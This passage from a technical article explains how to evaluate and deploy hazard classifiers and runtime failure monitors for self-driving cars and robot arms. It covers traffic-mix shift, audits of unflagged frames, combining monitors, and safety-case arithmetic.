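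Correction usually shifts the classifier's scores, so the old alarm threshold may no longer give the same false alarm rate. The tester should use separate recordings to choose a new threshold that restores the earlier rate, then compare how many hazards the classifier misses and how much a harmless car affects its output before and after correction. Otherwise, a classifier that just raises fewer alarms overall would appear to rely less on cars.

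Suppose the original classifier flagged 55% of harmless scenes with a car and missed 65% of hazards on empty roads. After correction, it flags 8% and misses 20% on the kinds of scenes it trained on, but flags 45% and misses 60% on the reserved kinds. The improvement barely extends beyond the kinds of scenes added to training. The next attempt should use more varied incidents or a better input, and it should be tested on a new reserved set, because the results on this one have already influenced the choice of remedy.

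## Deciding how far to rely on the classifier on the road

A corrected classifier may still react to harmless cars and miss some drifts. Whether it is good enough depends on how it is used, because mistakes have different consequences in different uses. SafeDAgger's classifier chooses frames for labelling and decides when the reference driver takes over. A manufacturer might also cite such a classifier as evidence that a car is safe.

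### What each use demands

To choose frames for labelling, a classifier only has to find hazards more often than random selection does. A false alarm wastes one label, and a miss loses one training example. If 20% of all frames are hazardous but 70% of flagged frames are, a flagged frame is 3.5 times as likely to be hazardous as a randomly selected one, and even a crude car detector may achieve that.

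If the classifier is used to hand over control, it has to raise the alarm early enough for a person or fallback system to act, because a miss can end in a crash. False alarms also matter more in this use, because a needless handover may give control to a person who is not watching the road or make a fallback system stop the car in moving traffic.

A claim that the car is safe also covers roads and traffic that the tester has not recorded. It therefore needs an upper limit on the rate of missed hazards and a reason to expect that limit to hold when the traffic changes.

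### The case for tolerating a cue

A cue-based classifier can be small, need little compute and be easy to train. Zhang and Cho also argue that a safety classifier should work better in unfamiliar states than the driving network does, because it is trained on an additional set of frames. However, the reference driver collects those frames too, so few of them show states that a competent driver avoids.

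The stronger, practical argument is that where nearly all hazards involve other cars and few harmless frames show one, an alarm at every car catches most hazards with few false alarms. This is enough for choosing frames and may be enough for a supervised trial on a single route.

The argument fails on roads where other cars and hazards occur together less often. Even on the original route, an explicit rule may be better than the classifier. If the operator wants the driving network to steer only on empty roads, a vehicle detector and a written rule can enforce that, and nobody will assume that the detector recognizes hazards in general.

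### When the traffic changes

Suppose the classifier has the flag rates from the worked example: 92% for hazards with a car, 35% for hazards without one, 55% for harmless frames with a car and 4% for harmless frames without one. Let $q$ be the share of hazardous frames that show a car, and $r$ the share of harmless frames that do. Then

$$\text{hazards caught} = 0.92\,q + 0.35\,(1-q), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = 0.55\,r + 0.04\,(1-r).$$

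The table applies these formulas to 10,000 frames, of which 2,000 are hazardous. In the original traffic, a car appears in 90% of hazardous frames and 10% of harmless ones. In the changed traffic, a car appears in 50% of both hazardous and harmless frames.

| | Original traffic | Changed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous frames with a car, without a car | 1,800, 200 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Harmless frames with a car, without a car | 800, 7,200 | 4,000, 4,000 |
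| Hazards caught | 1,726 of 2,000 (86%) | 1,270 of 2,000 (64%) |
| False alarms | 728 of 8,000 (9%) | 2,360 of 8,000 (30%) |
| Share of alarms that are real | 70% | 35% |

The classifier and the number of hazards are the same as before, but the classifier performs worse because more hazards now occur without a car and more cars are harmless. It is still useful for choosing frames, since 35% of the frames it flags are hazardous, compared with 20% of all frames. But it has become much worse for handing over control, because it misses 730 hazards instead of 274 and raises more than three times as many false alarms.

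The formulas also show that the false alarm rate would rise by 51 points if the traffic changed from no harmless frames showing a car to all of them showing one. That rise equals the effect of a harmless car on the flag rate, so if a classifier meets a pass mark of 10 points on a test of that effect, changes in the traffic mix can shift its false alarm rate by at most 10 points. If nobody knows the future mix, the cautious figures are those for the worst groups, 35% of hazards caught and 55% false alarms.

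All this assumes that the flag rate within each group stays the same, but it may change if the cars on a new road are closer or look different. The operator can estimate $r$ from ordinary recordings, because most frames are harmless and a vehicle detector can count the cars. Estimating $q$ is much harder because it requires a representative sample of hazards.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common hazards are. If hazards make up a share $\pi$ of frames, the classifier catches a share $c$ of them and the false alarm rate is $f$, then

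$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The example has hazards in 20% of frames, far more than one would expect in normal driving. With hazards in 1% of frames, the share falls to about 9% in the original traffic and 2% in the changed traffic.

### Hazards that never reach the training data

SafeDAgger adds only flagged frames to its training data. Zhang and Cho say this shrinks the training set "without losing important training examples", which is true only if the classifier flags those examples.

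In the original traffic, the classifier flags 2,454 of the 10,000 frames. If we assume for simplicity that labelling a frame reveals whether it is hazardous, the 440 harmless frames with a car that it flagged enter the training data as "safe", so the next classifier can learn that cars are often harmless. But the classifier doesn't flag 130 of the 200 hazards without a car, so they never enter the data and neither network learns from them. Repeated rounds can correct false alarms but not these misses. Among the hazards that do enter the data, 96% show a car, compared with 90% of all hazards in the driving.

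The original DAgger does not have this gap, because in the comparison it selected its training frames at random. At the same rates, 30,000 random frames would include about 390 of the hazards that the classifier misses on empty roads, while 30,000 flagged frames would include none. SafeDAgger may still catch some of these hazards late, for example when the classifier rates a drift "safe" until the car nears the edge of the road. The reference driver's recovery from there would enter the training data, but the earlier frames, in which a slight correction would have been enough, would still be missing.

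Zhang and Cho suggest that gradually raising the label threshold $\tau$ lets SafeDAgger keep much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee. With a high enough $\tau$, every frame counts as safe and the driving network always keeps control, as it does in DAgger after the initial round. But as their algorithm is written, a classifier that never outputs "unsafe" also selects no frames for training, so raising $\tau$ does not recover the missing hazards.

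The tester can fix this by also labelling a random sample of the unflagged frames. In the example, 7,546 frames are unflagged and 274 of them are hazardous. A random 5% sample has 377 frames and would contain about 14 hazards. Each sampled frame represents 20, so the tester would estimate about 280 missed hazards. The estimate is rough, because the sample might by chance contain from about 6 to 21 hazards, but labelling it adds only 15% to the work. If the sampled frames also go into the training data, each needs a weight of 20, because otherwise the flagged frames will greatly outnumber them.

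Random audits are inefficient when hazards are rare. By the rule of three, finding no hazards in 3,000 independent unflagged frames still allows a hazard rate of up to 0.1%. At 30 frames per second, that is up to 108 hazardous frames per hour of unflagged driving. A second sample can target situations where the classifier failed on separating frames, such as an empty road with the car off-centre. Crashes and human takeovers that happen without an alarm are also worth labelling, starting several seconds before the event. All labels should come from closed-loop simulation where possible.

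### Early warnings and error targets on robot arms

A classifier that hands over control has to detect the signs that precede a failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* with VLA-TuG, a monitor for networks that control robot arms. Like SafeDAgger's classifier, VLA-TuG is a small network that reads the internal features of a much larger one, but it also keeps a memory of earlier steps.

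A language model watched video of each failed run and marked when it went wrong, meaning the earliest point at which the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have taken over. The researchers then compared four ways of labelling the steps of a failed run:

- label every step up to that moment "failure" and drop the later steps
- label only about the last 2.4 seconds before it "failure", and drop the later steps
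- label those 2.4 seconds and everything afterwards "failure"
- label the whole run "failure", as *SAFE* does

The score was the share of failures that the monitor flagged by the marked moment, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Labelling every step before the failure worked best on LIBERO-X, a set of simulated tasks. The alternatives scored 24% to 50% lower on average, and labelling the steps after the failure lowered the score the most. On a smaller benchmark, the average differences were only 1% to 14%.

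Nobody has repeated this comparison for driving, but training on frames after a collision begins could plausibly make a classifier rely on the car cue. The other vehicle may fill the image in those frames, so the classifier could fit their labels by detecting large, nearby cars. Dropping those frames would remove one shortcut, although approaching cars would still be a cue.

On tasks that were not in the training data, VLA-TuG's advantage over *SAFE* depended on how new the task was. For new tasks that used familiar skills, VLA-TuG scored 40.2 out of 100 and *SAFE*'s version with a memory scored 40.4. For new combinations of familiar elements, VLA-TuG scored 47.0 and the memory version 41.2, although *SAFE*'s simpler version reached 46.2. For entirely new skills, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and the memory version 30.1. On a physical arm, the difference was less than a point.

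VLA-TuG also sets its alarm threshold to meet two targets, a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures flagged in time, whereas a conformal threshold limits only false alarms. VLA-TuG tests each candidate threshold on held-out runs and accepts it only if the error counts would be unlikely if the threshold missed either target. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the procedure 14 times with different splits of the data. On new runs of familiar tasks, both targets were met whenever the method had accepted a threshold. The table shows how often the false alarm target was met on unseen tasks.

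| False alarm target | Runs in which VLA-TuG accepted a threshold | Target held, among those runs | Target held with a constant conformal threshold | Target held with *SAFE*'s conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison favors VLA-TuG in two ways. Its percentages exclude the runs in which it accepted no threshold, while those for the conformal methods cover all 14 runs. Its thresholds were also much stricter. At the 20% target, its false alarm rate on familiar tasks was 10.4%, compared with 19.2% for the constant conformal threshold, so its rate could rise more on new tasks before exceeding the target. The stricter thresholds also meant that VLA-TuG missed more failures. On unseen tasks, it flagged 37%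 in time, compared with 62% for the constant threshold. At this setting, VLA-TuG was also required to flag at least 35% of failures in time, but on unseen tasks it did so in only four of its seven accepted runs.

Returning no threshold is still useful, because a developer learns from it that the classifier cannot meet the targets. By contrast, a conformal method always returns a threshold if it has enough runs, even for a classifier that misses most failures.

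The two targets also give a lower limit on the share of alarms that are real. At the 20% setting, this limit was 71% on LIBERO-X, where more than half of the runs failed. If only 1% of runs failed, the limit from the same targets would be below 2%.

### Monitors that use other signals

A monitor that doesn't learn from labelled failures cannot learn to associate cars with the "unsafe" label, but it may have other weaknesses.

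*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which measures how unfamiliar a camera image is. Its main component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder trains only on normal driving, it should reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly, and a large error triggers an alarm. In a simulator with added rain, snow, fog and darkness, the best version predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road. It raised false alarms in 12% of the harmless periods in these conditions and 5% in normal ones. Only 28% of its alarms in the changed conditions came before a failure.

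ThirdEye raises an alarm when heat maps of what influences the driving network's output look unusual. Uncertainty monitors instead measure how much several estimates of the steering angle differ. The estimates come either from separately trained copies of the driving network (an ensemble) or from repeated runs of one network with different units switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout).

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared all of these on 265 failures in the same simulator. Some failures came from extreme or milder weather and light, and others from driving networks that the testers had deliberately made faulty and run in normal sunshine. Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, then the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over warnings one to three seconds ahead.

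| Monitor | Extreme weather and light | Milder weather | Faulty driving network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95%, 72% | 84%, 44% | 57%, 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94%, 19% | 75%, 12% | 95%, 43% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 repeats | 96%, 22% | 83%, 26% | 95%, 63% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100%, 42% | 89%, 91% | 92%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100%, 100% | 90%, 91% | 93%, 98% |

SelfOracle did worst on faulty networks because the images looked normal and it has no information about what the driving network does with them. A slow drift on a familiar, empty road is the same kind of failure. The ensembles were the most accurate overall, and the one with five networks needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image. But Grewal and colleagues used the results to choose the best confidence level for each monitor, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They varied weather, light and network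 faults but not traffic, so the table doesn't show how these monitors respond to a harmless car.

An ensemble may have some of the same faults as the safety classifier. If the recordings contain few sharp bends, the outputs of the ensemble's models are likely to differ more on those bends, even where each model would drive safely. If no recording shows the last moments before a stop behind a stationary car, the models may all output the same decision to keep driving.

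Rules based on distance and speed need no training. A rule that raises an alarm when time to collision falls below two seconds won't be triggered by parked cars beside the road if the sensors place them correctly. It also catches a failure to brake, but it misses every drift on an empty road. A rule based on lane position and angle would complement the example classifier better, because the classifier already catches 92% of hazards that involve another car but only 35% of those that don't.

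*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes two further signals, inconsistent behaviour and deviations in a task's progress, that can be monitored without examples of failure. Successive driving plans can also be checked for inconsistency. Progress is less useful in driving, since a car drifting towards the verge is still moving along its route.

### Whether two monitors fail together

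Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches hazards that the classifier misses. Suppose an alarm from either one triggers a handover, and that on empty roads the classifier misses 130 of 200 hazards and the second monitor misses 60. If their errors were independent, the second monitor would miss 30% of the 130, or 39 hazards, for a combined miss rate of 19.5%. If it instead missed 55 of the 130 and only 5 of the other 70, the combined miss rate would be 27.5%, barely better than the second monitor's 30% on its own.

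The tester can count these joint misses by running both monitors on the same separating frames. The tester should count them separately for each group, because two monitors that both do worse on empty roads will share more misses overall than you would expect from their average miss rates. Grewal and colleagues report each monitor's results separately, so readers can't tell how many failures several monitors missed together. On the faulty networks, SelfOracle missed 43% of failures and ThirdEye missed 5%, so the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

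The classifier and the driving network are more likely to make the same errors if they share parts. SafeDAgger's classifier takes the driving network's features as input, so if those features represent a wall as open road, both may fail together. SelfOracle doesn't use those features, but it uses the same camera and similar training images. A distance rule that uses radar depends on neither the camera nor the training images, although radar and camera can still miss the same object for unrelated reasons.

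Requiring both monitors to agree has the opposite effect. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe a system that raises an alarm only when a robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are also uncertain. They require both because a robot can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its actions can be uncertain for a while even in a successful run. They note that the two scores are not independent. In the example, if the two monitors' errors were independent, requiring agreement would catch only 24.5% of the hazards on empty roads. Requiring agreement therefore suits a system that raises too many false alarms but is unsuitable for one that misses drifts.

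### Weighing safety against availability

A monitor can prevent every accident by never letting the car drive, so any measure of safety has to include what the monitor costs. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use three measures from an existing evaluation framework. When every frame counts equally, they are:

$$\text{safety gain} = \pi c, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \pi(1-c), \qquad \text{availability cost} = (1-\pi) f.$$

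Safety gain is the share of all frames that are hazardous and flagged. Residual hazard is the share that are hazardous but not flagged, and availability cost is the share that are harmless but flagged. In the original traffic, the example classifier has a safety gain of 17.3%, a residual hazard of 2.7% and an availability cost of 7.3%. In the changed traffic, its safety gain falls to 12.7%, while its residual hazard rises to 7.3% and its availability cost to 23.6%.

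Whether to hand over control when the classifier raises an alarm depends on how much harm a hazard does compared with a needless handover. In the original traffic, the classifier catches 1,726 hazards and raises 728 false alarms, so using it is worthwhile if preventing one hazard avoids more harm than 0.42 needless handovers cause. In the changed traffic, this threshold is 1.86. If only 1% of frames contained hazards, it would rise to about 10 in the original traffic and 46 in the changed traffic. These thresholds would be easy to meet if every handover worked and every hazard led to a crash. They are harder to meet when the reference driver cannot rescue the car or when a needless stop creates a new danger. A real calculation should also count each handover once, since a single handover can last for many frames.

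Salvi and colleagues' results show why all three measures are needed together. Their monitor uses the weather, road type, time of day and image quality to predict when a camera-based detector will miss an object. For dangerous failures to detect a stopped car ahead, its availability cost was only 3.2%, but its safety gain was zero. A neural network trained for the same job had a safety gain of 0.48% and flagged 77% of frames needlessly. A monitor that raised alarms at random had a safety gain of 0.15% and an availability cost of 43%.

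Salvi and colleagues attribute their monitor's low safety gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was least reliable. This may be part of the reason, but their monitor also left the largest residual hazard of the five they compared, 0.495%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same hazard rate for every monitor, yet the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. With about 2,300 test images, these rates correspond to roughly a dozen dangerous misses.

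### What separating frames add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Salvi and colleagues build one for stopped cars. They multiply the rate at which the detector misses a stopped car by the rate at which stopped cars appear, and assume conservatively that every miss ends in a crash. The miss rate is 23%. At 40 km/h, with ten images per second and one stopped car every 500 metres, a stopped car appears 0.0022 times per image. This gives 0.00051 crashes per image, or about one every three minutes. No one would accept that crash rate as it stands, and the researchers leave the judgement to a safety expert. The calculation is useful because it shows which assumptions and measurements matter most.

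The case applies only within stated operating conditions, which are written in the format of ISO 34503, a standard for describing where and when an automated car may drive. These conditions exclude, for example, clear nights on city streets with a particular combination of brightness and contrast. A separate monitor has to detect when the car leaves the permitted conditions. For a classifier that relies on other cars, the conditions would also need to cover traffic, because the classifier's performance changes with the traffic mix even if the weather and the road stay the same.

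ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm that can occur when no component is broken. As Grewal and colleagues describe the standard, such failures can come from unfamiliar conditions outside the car or from weaknesses within the system. A test with an unfamiliar wall across the road provides evidence about unfamiliar conditions, and a test of drifts on a familiar road provides evidence about weaknesses within the system, so passing one test does not make up for failing the other.

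Separating frames into groups gives a miss rate for each group of hazards. Suppose a road has ten hazards per 1,000 km, nine of them with another car. In the worked example, the upper ends of the 95% intervals for the miss rates are 12.6% with a car and 71% without one. The expected number of missed hazards is then at most about $9 \times 0.126 + 1 \times 0.71$, or 1.8 per 1,000 km. If only five of the ten hazards involve a car, this limit rises to 4.2. The original average miss rate alone would not show this increase.

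The number of hazards per 1,000 km has to be measured on the road, because the tester chose how many separating frames to build for each group. The case also needs evidence that simulated miss rates hold on real roads, that alarms come early enough, and that the fallback driver can prevent the harm. Retraining either network invalidates the measured rates. A change in traffic may leave the rates valid but change how much weight each one should get, so the operator should keep comparing traffic on the road with the mix used in the case, and recalculate when they diverge.
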